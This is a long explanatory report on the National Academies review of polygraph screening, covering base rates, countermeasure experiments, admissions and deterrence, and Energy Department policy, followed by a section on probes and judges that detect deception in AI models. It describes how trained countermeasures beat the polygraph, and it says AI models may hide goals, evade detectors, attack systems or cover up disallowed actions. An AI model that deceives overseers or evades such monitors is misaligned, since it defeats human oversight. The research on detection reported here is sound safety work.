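| Group | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | False positive index | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects, 1 in 2 guilty | 2,500 | About 585 | 0.23 | 81% |
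| Employees, 1 in 1,000 guilty | 5 | About 1,170 | About 230 | 0.4% |

A detective learns something useful when a suspect fails this test, but a security officer who uses it to screen the workforce learns very little when an employee fails, because more than 99 percent of the employees who fail are innocent. The committee therefore warned that someone who is satisfied with the polygraph in criminal cases should not assume that it is suitable for screening.

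A more accurate test would help, but not enough. National Academies Press' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the review, gives the index for a base rate of one in 1,000:

| Share of guilty people caught | A = 0.60 | A = 0.70 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 741 | 634 | 452 | 208 |
| 50% | 545 | 411 | 232 | 70 |
| 20% | 370 | 240 | 104 | 20 |

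Raising the test's accuracy index, A, from 0.60 to 0.90 reduces the number of innocent people flagged per guilty person caught by a factor of between about 4 and 18, depending on the threshold. Moving from a population in which one person in 1,000 is guilty to one in which half are guilty reduces it by a factor of 999. In the committee's model, if one employee in 1,000 were a spy, a test that caught 80 percent of spies and flagged only one innocent person for each spy caught would need an A of about 0.998. No study of acceptable quality supports an accuracy close to that for polygraph screening.

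Nobody knows the real base rate, but one in 1,000 may be too high for espionage. The committee noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If there had been ten spies, the base rate would be one in 10,000. A test with an A of 0.90 that caught 80 percent of them would flag about 2,000 innocent agents for each spy it caught.

The base rate also depends on which acts count. If the target were any security infraction, most employees would be guilty and the test would produce few false positives. But a list of people who had once left a computer on would not help find a spy. The unresolved question about the 85 employees therefore affects every number in this calculation.

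### What a pass means

Agencies have mostly avoided large numbers of false positives by choosing thresholds that few people fail. In 2001 the Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinees, or 3 percent, had reacted significantly or disclosed substantive information. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, the bureau tested about 700 employees. Its director said in April 2002 that fewer than 1 percent of them still had unresolved results.

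Fienberg's committee calculated what share of serious violators such programs would catch, assuming that nearly everyone who fails is innocent:

| Share of all examinees who fail | A = 0.70 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 25% | 48% |
| 1% | 7% | 13% | 30% |

Hanssen spied over about 15 years. If he had taken three tests in that time at the 1 percent threshold, and the results had been independent, his chance of failing at least once would have been 34 percent with an A of 0.80 and 66 percent with an A of 0.90. The committee similarly thought the tests would probably never have caught him unless their accuracy was unrealistically high. Even if he had failed, he would have been one of many employees who did, nearly all of them innocent. Results from the same person may also resemble one another, in which case repeated tests would help less than this calculation suggests.

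A threshold that few people fail may still deter spies, but passing is then very weak evidence that someone is not a spy. In the committee's example, one employee in 1,000 is a spy. With the threshold that catches 20 percent of spies, 8 of the 9,959 employees who pass are spies, or about one in 1,245. Yet the committee found that many polygraph and counterintelligence officials believed passing the test cleared a person of suspicion. After new employees passed, some agencies gave them full access to classified material before finishing their background checks.

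A low threshold causes its own problems. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, according to a commission headed by William Webster, a former director of the FBI. The affected officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, and morale suffered badly. The Webster commission recommended testing only the employees who could do the most damage. This would reduce the number of false positives, but Fienberg's committee pointed out that it would not make a false positive less likely for an innocent person who takes the test.

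### Using the polygraph as a first stage

Supporters of screening can reply that the polygraph does not have to identify spies on its own. Doctors screen for cancer with mammograms and prostate-specific antigen tests, even though most positive results are false, because they can follow up with a biopsy. An agency could likewise investigate everyone who fails a polygraph test. This was official policy at the Energy Department, which prohibited action against an employee solely because of a polygraph result.

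The reply has some merit. In the committee's table, the 1,606 employees who fail include eight spies, while a random group of that size would include between one and two. An agency that can investigate only some of its staff would do better to start with the people who fail. But the advantage depends heavily on accuracy. With an A of 0.80, about 3,600 people would fail, including eight spies, only about twice as many as in a random group of that size.

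The value of a first stage also depends on the second one. As Fienberg's committee explains in an appendix, a person counts as positive in serial testing only after failing every test. If the tests are independent, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false positive rates. The following example starts with the committee's polygraph test, which flags 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of innocent people, and adds two hypothetical follow-up tests:

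| Procedure | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph alone | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| Polygraph, then an independent test of the same quality | 6.4 | 256 | 40 |
| Polygraph, then an independent test that flags 90% of spies and 1% of innocent people | 7.2 | 16 | 2.2 |

An accurate follow-up test would solve most of the problem. Doctors can follow up a positive cancer screen with a biopsy, but the committee knew of no test for spies that was more accurate than the polygraph and could be used this way. A second polygraph test would probably help less than the middle row indicates, because its errors would not be independent of the first test's. An innocent scientist who is alarmed by the word "espionage" at one examination may well react the same way at the next.

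The alternative is a detailed investigation, but that is expensive, and nobody has measured how accurate it is. At the Energy Department, further investigation almost always cleared people who had reacted on the polygraph, except for those who had made admissions. Good investigations would produce this record if the department employs almost no spies, but so would investigations that missed every spy.

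An agency could also give employees another test first, to raise the proportion of spies among those who take the polygraph. If that test raised the proportion from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the false positive index for a polygraph with an A of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 80 percent would fall from 208 to 21. Fienberg's committee found no research on this idea, on whether the polygraph works better early or late in a series of tests, or on whether it adds anything to background checks and the other methods agencies already use.

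Some screening problems suit the polygraph better. The committee gave the example of questioning hundreds of prisoners captured in Afghanistan in late 2001, a sizable proportion of whom might have belonged to Al Qaeda. Interrogators did not suspect each prisoner of a particular act, but they knew details of the group's training camps that few outsiders would recognize, so they could have used a concealed information test. Translation and cultural differences would have made the charts harder to interpret, but the higher base rate and more specific questions would have avoided two of the main obstacles to screening employees at a weapons laboratory.

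## Experiments on examinees who try to influence the result

The screening calculations assumed that spies react to the questions much as volunteers and suspects do. A spy might instead use a countermeasure, which is anything an examinee does on purpose to change the result. Fienberg's committee thought countermeasures might be the most serious problem with using the polygraph in practice.

### Why comparing reactions leaves an opening

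The score on a comparison question test depends on the difference between two reactions:

difference = reaction to comparison question − reaction to relevant question

The reaction to the relevant question is subtracted from the reaction to the comparison question. A positive difference counts toward a truthful verdict and a negative one toward a deceptive verdict. Thomas Kuczek and Raymond Nelson explain the consequences in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2022). Suppose a guilty person's reactions measure 4 on the comparison question and 6 on the relevant one, a difference of −2. If the reaction to the comparison question were 8, the difference would be +2, and the person would look truthful even though the reaction to the relevant question had not changed.

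Making every reaction stronger or weaker would at worst make the test inconclusive, according to Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*. A guilty person has to reverse the pattern of reactions expected of them, while an innocent person who fears a false positive only has to strengthen theirs.

According to Honts (1987), in *Interpreting Research on Polygraph Countermeasures*, an examinee who wants to beat a concealed information test only has to make their reactions to the options equivalent, so that the true option no longer stands out. Innocent people can't aim for this, because they don't know which option is true.

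The committee concluded that people can consciously alter every bodily response the polygraph measures. Experiments are needed to determine whether they can do so convincingly, at the right moments and in front of an examiner.

### Drugs and mental methods

Researchers have studied three classes of countermeasure: drugs, mental techniques and physical actions. Honts separates those that change the body's general state, as drugs do, from those that examinees use at particular points in the test. Drugs should work poorly against a comparison question test, since they are likely to affect reactions to both the relevant and the comparison questions.

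The drug experiments had mixed results, and the main ones used concealed information tests. In 1981, researchers reported that a tranquilizer made a small group of students harder to detect, at doses the examiner did not notice. In 1992, another team gave the same dose of the same drug, with a different staged crime, and found no effect from it or from two other drugs. Fienberg's committee thought the evidence pointed to little or no effect but that a firm conclusion was premature. All the participants were undergraduates, and nobody had studied how the effect varied with the dose.

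Results for mental techniques were also inconsistent. Studies from 1962 and 1987 suggested that some of them reduced accuracy, while two from the 1990s found fairly weak effects. The effects appeared mainly in skin conductance. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes two experiments in which mental countermeasures made skin conductance significantly less useful for detection but did not affect a measure of breathing. According to *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*, Japanese examiners record several bodily responses, which should limit the effect of mental countermeasures that they cannot see.

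### The effect of brief training

Charles Honts and his colleagues found much larger effects when they trained people. Their 1994 paper, *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, reports an experiment with 120 members of the public, 100 of whom were guilty of a staged crime. The researchers trained 80 of the guilty participants in either a physical or a mental countermeasure, and about half of them beat the test, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The mental and physical methods worked equally well.

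*Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* reports a 40-person experiment in which a physical and a mental method also made a concealed information test less accurate. The physical method had the larger effect.

In these experiments, a research assistant coached the participants. Honts and colleagues say they designed the training to imitate how hostile intelligence officers would prepare someone to infiltrate the US government. The imitation was very modest, because the training was brief and the participants did not risk losing a career or going to prison.

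### Attempts without training

People who improvise countermeasures seem to do much worse. In the 2001 experiment, 96 participants stole an envelope containing $1 and another 96 did not. Afterward, 86 of the guilty participants and 44 of the innocent ones said they had tried at least one countermeasure. The attempts did not significantly change the guilty participants' scores. Innocent participants who tried a countermeasure averaged about −4, while those who tried none averaged about +5, so the attempts appeared to make innocent people look more deceptive.

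That result needs some caution because the researchers did not assign anyone to use countermeasures, and innocent people who were already reacting strongly to the accusation may have been more likely to try them. The later experiment by Honts and Reavy did not find the same harm. Of their 250 participants, 97 guilty and 23 innocent people reported trying countermeasures, but the attempts had no significant effect on either group's scores.

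Reading about countermeasures may not help examinees much either. In *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test* (2007), Honts and Alloway gave half of their 40 participants a book that explained the test and possible countermeasures. A week later, all the participants took a version of the Test of Espionage and Sabotage. The book had no significant effect on the test's validity, and they concluded that fears about freely available information "seem unfounded."

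This conclusion is too strong for an experiment with only ten people in each group. If five of the ten guilty participants with the book had passed, and only one of the ten without it, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. Honts and Alloway also found that people who reported using countermeasures looked less truthful. But if most of those people were guilty, as was the case in the other two experiments, they might have looked less truthful even without countermeasures.

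### Whether examiners can spot the attempts

An early study by Honts and his colleagues suggested that examiners could detect countermeasures, but most of their later work suggested otherwise. In the 1994 experiment, countermeasures were hard to detect with instruments or by observation.

For the 2001 experiment, three instructors from the Defense Department's polygraph institute read the printed charts and rated how likely each person was to have used a countermeasure. Their ratings had almost no relationship to what the participants reported, with an average correlation of −0.01. With 130 people reporting attempts, the three instructors had 390 chances to identify one. They made only 44 accusations, 21 of them against people innocent of the theft. The instructors might have done better if they had watched the participants, although most of the reported attempts were mental and would have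 been hard to see.

Several agencies told Fienberg's committee that they may treat suspected countermeasures like a failed test, so mistaken accusations matter. In a 1999 Ohio case that Honts and colleagues quote, a police examiner testified that people use countermeasures only "to cover deception." The 44 innocent participants who admitted trying countermeasures are evidence against that claim.

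Polygraph examiners reply that better equipment and training have made countermeasures easier to detect. *Polygraph Principles* (Krapohl, 2013) says that movement sensors improve the detection of physical countermeasures. One of its sources, *Improving the Detection of Physical Countermeasures With Chair Sensors* (Ogilvie and Dutton, 2008), reanalyzed another researcher's unpublished data. The US government has required such sensors since at least 2006, and the American Polygraph Association since 2012.

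Krapohl acknowledges that the sensors have not proved useful against other kinds of countermeasure, but he says only physical ones have been shown to work. In the 1994 experiment, however, the mental method worked just as well, so the sensors address only part of the problem.

John R. Schwartz, the head of polygraph testing at US Customs and Border Protection, made a bolder claim, which a website critical of the polygraph reproduces in *CBP Polygraph Chief John R. Schwartz Claims "Sophisticated Countermeasures Can Be Routinely Identified"*. He based it on a criminal investigation, begun in 2011, into teaching people to beat the test. He added that examiners need proper training and strict quality control. Cases of people known to have been taught could show how often examiners catch them, but judging the claim also requires knowing how often examiners accuse people who did not try to beat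 the test.

Kuczek and Nelson offer a more cautious defense. They argue that an examinee has to act systematically to reverse the pattern of reactions, which may be easier to notice. Random activity is harder to recognize but less likely to work. This obstacle is plausible, though they do not claim it is decisive. They describe both using and detecting countermeasures as complex and ask for more research, including on automated detection. They also warn that examiners who are too quick to suspect countermeasures may produce more false positives.

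Another approach is to find a measurement that is harder to influence. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test*, trained participants in mental countermeasures and recorded their brain waves. During the test, participants received feedback on how well they were concealing what they knew. The countermeasures made the brain's response to recognized items a weaker sign of concealment, but the response to the feedback still separated the groups with an A of 0.86. This is encouraging, but only for concealed information tests.

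Even a perfect detector of countermeasures would not identify spies. In the experiment by Honts and Reavy, about 18 percent of innocent participants reported trying countermeasures. If the same share of innocent employees tried them in the earlier example of 10,000 employees and ten spies, the detector would flag about 1,800 innocent people. Fienberg's committee warned against assuming that laboratory rates apply in the field, but it expected nearly everyone using countermeasures in screening to be innocent of spying.

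### What the committee made of the evidence

Fienberg's committee also wanted evidence before accepting that anyone can easily beat the polygraph, since examinees would have to recognize the types of question, control their reactions and hide what they were doing from a trained examiner. All the experiments it reviewed used staged crimes, and most used researchers or their assistants as examiners. Experienced interrogators might notice more, and the committee knew of no study in which examiners had systematically tried to detect and deter countermeasures. But a person with more at stake might practice longer and perform better. The committee thought the experiments could overstate or understate the effect of countermeasures in real examinations.

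The review also called for other laboratories to repeat the work, because most of the evidence for large effects came from Honts and his colleagues. A peculiarity of their methods could have affected several of the experiments. Honts has long defended the comparison question test, however, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate its weaknesses.

Few of the studies checked whether a countermeasure had produced the intended bodily reaction. If a trained person passed, the countermeasure might have worked as planned, or the training might have changed the person's behavior in some other way. Without knowing which, researchers can't say when the countermeasure would fail. Researchers also hadn't identified a distinctive bodily pattern for each type of countermeasure. Such patterns would have made examiners' claims to detect countermeasures more credible.

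The most important omission was research on people with extensive training and strong motivation. Fienberg's committee thought that intelligence agencies might have done such research in secret. It made specific requests to the agencies, and some members attended a classified briefing, but the committee reported that none of this revealed any such research, and it could not confirm whether any existed. Any secret studies would have lacked the open criticism and replication that help researchers correct mistakes.

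### From naive examinees to determined opponents

The committee limited its favorable conclusion about specific-incident tests to people like those in the studies, who had no training in countermeasures. This limit matters more for screening than for most police work, because the few people an agency hopes to find by screening its staff may have a foreign intelligence service helping them prepare. The committee considered it reasonable to expect such services to try to help.

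Even excellent results with untrained people do not show how the test would perform against these opponents. Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten spies among 10,000 employees with the lower threshold, some of the spies can produce charts that look exactly like those of innocent people. The test will flag only 16 percent of those spies, the same share as for innocent employees, compared with 80 percent of the other spies.

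| Spies whose charts look innocent | Spies flagged, on average | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per spy flagged | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1,598 | 200 | 0.90 |
| 5 of 10 | 4.8 | 1,598 | 333 | 0.70 |
| All 10 | 1.6 | 1,598 | About 1,000 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, A is the average of 0.90 for the untrained spies and 0.50 for the others. In the last row, the test is no better at finding spies than picking employees at random. Yet a study of untrained volunteers would give an A of 0.90 in all three situations, however many volunteers it included. The number of employees who fail would also barely change, so the agency would see no sign of the problem.

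Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. A well-supported theory of the test could help researchers predict which countermeasures would work, but direct evidence would have to come from testing trained people who are trying hard to pass. The same applies to AI models that might learn to evade a detector. Fienberg's committee saw a "realistic possibility" that the most serious security violators could defeat the polygraph.

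## Admissions, deterrence and what agencies did after the review

Most of the evidence against polygraph screening concerns the charts, but agencies often defend the test on the grounds that people make admissions during examinations and that the prospect of an examination may discourage wrongdoing.

### What the agencies say they gain

The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003), the record of a September hearing, contains a strong public statement of this case. Kyle McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, had read classified summaries of other agencies' experience with screening. He testified that examinations had exposed applicants whom foreign governments had directed to seek jobs in American agencies. He said employees and contractors had admitted giving classified information to foreign intelligence services, trying to contact foreign officers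 in secret, and planning espionage. Agencies, he said, had used such admissions to end some clandestine relationships and prevent others.

Screening is supposed to find these people, and other methods had sometimes missed them. The Defense Department reported in 2000 that security staff had already interviewed and investigated everyone who disclosed significant information in its counterintelligence examinations, but had not discovered that information. In most cases, it came out in conversation with the examiner. Smaller admissions can help too, because a foreign intelligence service can't easily blackmail employees over something their agency already knows.

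The National Security Agency seems to have valued the polygraph mainly for the admissions it prompted. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Office of Technology Assessment found in 1983 that agency officials who decided on clearances cared more about people's admissions than about their test results.

The case for polygraph screening is probably stronger for applicants than for existing staff. Fienberg's committee noted that wrongly rejecting an applicant usually harms the government less than wrongly suspecting a trained scientist. The harm also depends on the job, since an agency can replace a prospective baggage screener more easily than a nuclear physicist.

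McSlarrow accepted much of the review's criticism and told the senators that screening would certainly miss some guilty people. But he argued that background checks miss people too, and nobody proposes abandoning them. He compared a failed polygraph test to an anonymous tip, which investigators follow up even though it may be mistaken or malicious. He called using several imperfect methods together "defense in depth."

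The comparison is imperfect because investigators don't solicit an anonymous tip about every employee, whereas screening produces many leads, nearly all of them false. The details of the successes McSlarrow described also remained classified, so it is hard to judge how much the polygraph contributed to them.

### Utility without validity

Fienberg's committee did not dispute that people make admissions, but it objected to treating those admissions as evidence that the charts are accurate. An examination may be useful because the charts reveal deception, the examiner notices something in the person's manner, people confess, testing deters them, or it reassures the public. Only the first of these shows that the test is valid. Any procedure that people believed in could produce admissions, deterrence and reassurance.

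Psychologists have studied the effect of believing that a machine can detect lies by attaching people to an inert machine and telling them it is a lie detector, a method called the bogus pipeline. In a 1978 experiment by Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi, students received advance information about how to answer a classroom test. When questioned, 13 of the 20 students attached to the machine admitted they had received it, compared with 1 of the 20 who were not attached. An agency that saw the same increase in admissions with a real polygraph might easily conclude that its charts were detecting lies.

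Separating the two effects would require three groups of similar people. Suppose 10 percent of the first group admit something in an ordinary interview, 30 percent of the second when attached to an inert machine, and 32 percent of the third when attached to a real polygraph. The polygraph examination would have more than tripled the rate of admissions, but only 2 of the 22 additional percentage points would come from the real charts. The committee found no study that compared real charts with false ones, so it could not tell whether a real polygraph produces more admissions than an inert machine.

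An admission made before the charting begins, such as Wen Ho Lee's, cannot result from the charts. The committee thought an admission clearly supported the test's validity only if it came in response to questions about a part of the chart that had correctly indicated deception. If someone reacts to a question about leaking documents and then admits an unreported foreign contact, the agency has learned something useful, but the admission does not show that the chart was right.

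Investigators also need to confirm the admission without relying on the polygraph, because some confessions are false. In a 1991 study, Meyer and Youngjohn showed people a fake chart with a strong reaction to a question about a minor theft they had not committed. Afterward, 17 percent confessed to the theft.

The agencies did not record when in an examination people made admissions, so the committee could not use their screening records to assess accuracy. Figures from the FBI show why this matters. Between 1994 and 2001, the bureau gave about 27,000 polygraph examinations to job applicants:

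| Outcome | Number of examinations |
|---|---|
| Examiner judged the applicant deceptive | More than 5,800 |
| – after an admission that ruled out employment | About 2,300 |
| – after an admission of something the applicant had not disclosed earlier | About 1,700 |
| – without a direct admission | More than 1,800 |

The failure rate was about 21 percent, but only about 7 percent of the examinations ended in failure without an admission. The share of applicants who failed on their charts alone was probably even lower, because the bureau also failed people it suspected of using countermeasures.

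The FBI figures also have no comparison group. Some of the roughly 4,000 applicants who made admissions might have made them in an equally thorough interview without a polygraph. The Energy Department's 85 admissions have the same limitation.

### Does the polygraph deter spies?

The committee thought the polygraph probably had some deterrent value but found no direct research on this. A test that doesn't work can still deter people, just as a window sticker advertising a nonexistent alarm may deter burglars. The polygraph may lead a potential spy to avoid certain jobs, obey the rules or resign before an examination.

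The committee heard many anecdotes about deterrence. One concerned John Anthony Walker, a retired naval officer who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union. His handlers had reportedly told him to wait until he reached the highest position that did not require a polygraph test, then to spy, refuse further promotion, and retire if the navy insisted on promoting him. If the story is accurate, the polygraph had the benefit of keeping Walker out of some sensitive jobs. But it did not stop him from spying, and his handlers could plan around the test because they knew which jobs required it.

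This suggests that unpredictable testing would deter people more. The committee drew the same inference from research on other kinds of surveillance. For example, drug use in the US armed services fell when they introduced frequent random drug tests. That evidence is only indirect, since a urine test detects drugs far more directly than a polygraph detects espionage.

The polygraph may also deter honest people, who may turn down jobs or resign for fear of a false positive. If people believe the test is accurate, honest people have less to fear from it and dishonest people have more. An agency therefore benefits when people trust the polygraph, but they may stop trusting it when they see evidence against it. McSlarrow replied that even people trained in countermeasures cannot be sure they will succeed. This is a reasonable argument for some deterrent effect, but it doesn't establish how large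 the effect is.

### The danger of believing in the test

Fienberg's committee worried more about security officials trusting the polygraph too much than about other examinees doing so, because officials who overestimate the test may relax other precautions or spend money on it that would do more good elsewhere. Some people suggested to the committee that employees might watch their colleagues less carefully if everyone has to take the test.

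Security officials take polygraph tests themselves, so an agency cannot easily encourage its staff to trust the polygraph while keeping those officials skeptical of it. The evidence for this danger came largely from the committee's conversations with officials and is as anecdotal as the evidence for deterrence.

The committee preferred to reduce the need for screening. It supported the approach of John Hamre's commission on security at the Energy Department's laboratories. That commission recommended using the polygraph "sparingly as a screening tool," along with management and technological changes that would make espionage harder to commit and easier to notice. If such changes worked, a spy who passed the polygraph would do less damage.

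### Research by agencies that rely on the test

The Defense Department's polygraph institute sponsored research on the polygraph while training examiners and developing new uses for the test. Fienberg's committee saw an obvious conflict of interest. Researchers could expect the institute to prefer evidence that the polygraph works over evidence that people can beat it.

The committee requested relevant studies from all the federal agencies that screened employees with the polygraph. They sent a great deal of material, but two agencies did not provide unclassified reports that the committee had specifically requested, even though published work had cited them. One agency said it had to protect its sources and methods. The other handled the request under the Freedom of Information Act and said it would not respond until at least January 2003, after the committee was due to finish.

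The committee also heard more serious allegations, most apparently about events in the early 1990s. Agencies had reportedly barred researchers from presenting studies at professional meetings, recalled potentially inflammatory findings, and removed researchers from their positions. One researcher reportedly had to take his name off a journal article because his employer disliked it. The committee did not investigate these reports but considered them numerous and credible enough to mention.

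If agencies had suppressed unfavorable studies, the remaining studies they funded would probably show higher accuracy than independent ones. The committee found no such pattern, which is mildly reassuring. But the comparison was crude, because researchers in government and universities had close connections and it was often unclear how independent a study was.

To reduce the conflict, the committee recommended assigning a substantial part of future research to organizations that had no operational responsibility for detecting deception and no commitment to a particular technique. It praised the polygraph institute for submitting work to peer-reviewed journals and using outside reviewers, but thought these steps did not go far enough. Security agencies would still study practical matters such as training and quality control, and provide data to the wider program.

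Research on countermeasures posed a harder problem, because published results might help spies beat the test. Secrecy would reduce that risk but would also limit the number, and probably the quality, of scientists who could work on countermeasures. The committee left the decision about secrecy to policymakers.

### How the Energy Department responded

Congress had ordered the Energy Department to take the review into account, but the department first proposed keeping its screening program. In its April 14 notice, *Polygraph Examination Regulations* (2003), the department pointed out that even a test with few false positives would identify some guilty people. It also argued that the committee had weighed costs and benefits by its own values, while Congress had told the department to minimize the risk of releasing secrets. With the country at war in Iraq, the department did not want to appear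 to be relaxing controls on nuclear weapons information. In the press release *DOE Issues Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking On Polygraph Use* (2003), Secretary Spencer Abraham cited the department's obligation to use "the best tools available."

The first argument is weak, because investigating employees at random would also identify some guilty people. The polygraph must find enough of them to justify its drawbacks. The argument about values is stronger, since the committee agreed that elected officials or their appointees should make these tradeoffs. But the committee had warned that losing skilled scientists and relaxing other precautions could harm national security, so those drawbacks are also relevant to the goal Congress had set.

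Officials were more comfortable with the committee's fallback advice to use a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, which was already the department's policy. McSlarrow later argued that the committee's main conclusion applied only to decisions based solely on polygraph results. The conclusion was broader than that, stating that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening."

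In September 2003 McSlarrow told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that he wanted to reduce mandatory screening from potentially more than 20,000 people to about 4,500 with access to the most sensitive information. About 6,000 others would be eligible for random tests. In January 2005 the Department of Energy replaced its original proposal with the *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005), which largely followed his plan.

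The final rule, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), went further. It ended general polygraph screening from October 30, 2006. The department would instead review the security files of applicants for certain high-risk positions, and of employees in those positions every five years. It would require a polygraph test only in five situations:

- The review raised concerns about foreign connections that warranted a test.
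- An employee's work within the department involved another agency that required a test for access.
- Another agency requested a test before an employee moved there.
- The department selected an employee for a random evaluation.
- The department was investigating a specific incident.

The Congressional Research Service reported that the department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007. If they reacted at the same rate as the first 2,000 employees in the old program, there would be about 85 to 106 significant responses, compared with 850 if the department tested 20,000.

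The rule met only some of the committee's objections. Testing people after a specific concern arises should raise the proportion of guilty people among those tested. But employees chosen at random, whom nobody suspects of anything, can still face the same general questions as before. The department defended random tests as a deterrent, citing the committee's remark that they probably deter people better than predictable tests.

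Only one of the ten sources that commented on the 2005 proposal supported the department's reliance on the polygraph. Officials replied that Congress had ordered a new polygraph program and that the law did not let them abandon testing entirely. They kept the ban on adverse personnel actions based solely on test results and applied the same principle to decisions about access to secrets.

Three commenters asked for an independent board to oversee the examinations. The department refused, saying that examinees could submit complaints, examiners had to meet strict training standards, and the Defense Department's polygraph institute regularly reviewed the program. Those reviews might catch departures from approved procedure, but they were not independent in the way the commenters wanted, because the institute also trained examiners.

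Officials did agree to require audio and video recordings of every examination. Researchers could use these recordings to establish when people made admissions, one of the committee's main concerns. But the department adopted the requirement to protect examiners and examinees, and declined to release the recordings routinely.

### After the new rule

Congress also provided $500,000 for the National Science Foundation and the White House science office to jointly study new security evaluation techniques. According to the Congressional Research Service, the resulting 2006 report found little theoretical work on the links between human reactions and deception. It also called for better access to data on security breaches and concluded that the polygraph has value as a deterrent. This conclusion came from workshops, so it does not supply the direct evidence that the Fienberg committee had found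 lacking. Congress had asked which federal agencies should support further research, but the report made no recommendation.

Other parts of the government expanded their use of lie detection. In 2008 the Pentagon increased its counterintelligence screening and began using outside contractors for the tests. It also decided to issue handheld lie detectors to troops, beginning in Afghanistan. Fienberg objected that sending the devices into the field without serious scientific assessment, for use by untrained personnel, was "a mockery of what we advocated." George W. Bush's outgoing administration then issued a legal opinion that federal agencies no longer had to follow a roughly forty-year-old memorandum from President Lyndon Johnson limiting polygraph use.

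Supporters of the polygraph continued to defend it on two grounds. The CIA said that classified research showed the test was accurate enough, a claim outsiders could not check. Others conceded that its accuracy was doubtful but considered it useful as part of a broader security program. The Energy Department's rule fits the second position better, since it forbids adverse decisions based on the test alone but keeps random testing as a deterrent. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

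## Experiments with detectors of deception and hidden goals in AI models

A language model is a program that learns to produce text, first from a very large collection of writing and then from feedback that rewards good answers. The feedback can only reward behavior that a person or an automatic grader can see, so a model might learn to give acceptable answers under observation while pursuing another goal, and to deny that goal when asked. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post about research at the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) mentions cases in which the company's Claude models and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These incidents have made detection a practical concern, though they don't prove that any model has a lasting hidden goal.

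In some experiments, researchers try to judge whether a particular reply is a lie, which is like giving a polygraph test about a known theft. In others, they audit a whole model for a goal that nobody has named in advance and that may not exist, which is more like screening a laboratory's staff for spies.

A detector that classifies individual replies accurately can still work poorly in an audit. It helps only if someone asks the model about the right goal, and each additional question raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector flags 1 percent of honest replies and its errors are independent, an auditor who asks 40 questions of a model that answers honestly has about a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

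### How the detectors work

A language model divides text into short pieces called tokens and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. These numbers are the internal activity that a probe takes as input.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, set the pattern for much of the later work. Their main probe works like this:

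1. The researchers instruct a model to be honest or dishonest, then have it process the same true statement under each instruction.
2. They record the activity at one layer while the model processes the statement, leaving out the end.
3. They fit a linear classifier to the recordings. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
4. To judge a new reply, they calculate a score for each token and take the average.
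5. They run the probe on replies to ordinary, harmless requests and set the threshold at the score that only 1 percent of those replies exceed.

The score for a token is:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the recorded numbers. Fitting the classifier means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the honest examples from the dishonest ones. The last step in the list fixes the false positive rate at 1 percent for harmless requests only. Honest answers to awkward questions may score higher, and the probe would then flag more than 1 percent of them.

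Other detectors question the model after it has replied. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a probe on conversations in which a model said which country a city was in. They told the model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. They then asked whether it had lied in its last message, and the probe read the model's internal activity at the "yes" or "no." An older method, from Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023), asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and measures how strongly the model favors each answer. This method needs the model's word probabilities but not its internal activity.

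A fourth approach uses a second language model as a judge. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the judge reads both the reasoning and the reply. In the experiments by Cooney and colleagues, the judge rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a detection.

### A strong early result and its correction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe using cases where a model was told to be dishonest, then tested it on scenarios that gave a model a motive to deceive, such as having insider trading to conceal. They reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

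When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could match that figure only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the published method. The method averages the token scores in each harmless reply and sets the threshold so that 1 percent of replies exceed it. The code instead pools all the token scores and sets the threshold so that 1 percent of tokens exceed it. With the threshold set as the method describes, sensitivity on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

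The correction changed the threshold but not the probe's scores, so the accuracy index, A, stayed the same. Fewer lies scored above the corrected threshold, so it must have been higher than the original, which was probably flagging more than 1 percent of harmless replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small choices, such as which layer to read, could change sensitivity a great deal.

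A sensitivity of 73 percent is still substantial, and it suggests that what a probe learns from instructed dishonesty can partly carry over to other situations. But the models in the experiment deceived because of the situation described to them, and the results might differ for a model whose training had given it something to hide.

### Models trained to keep a secret

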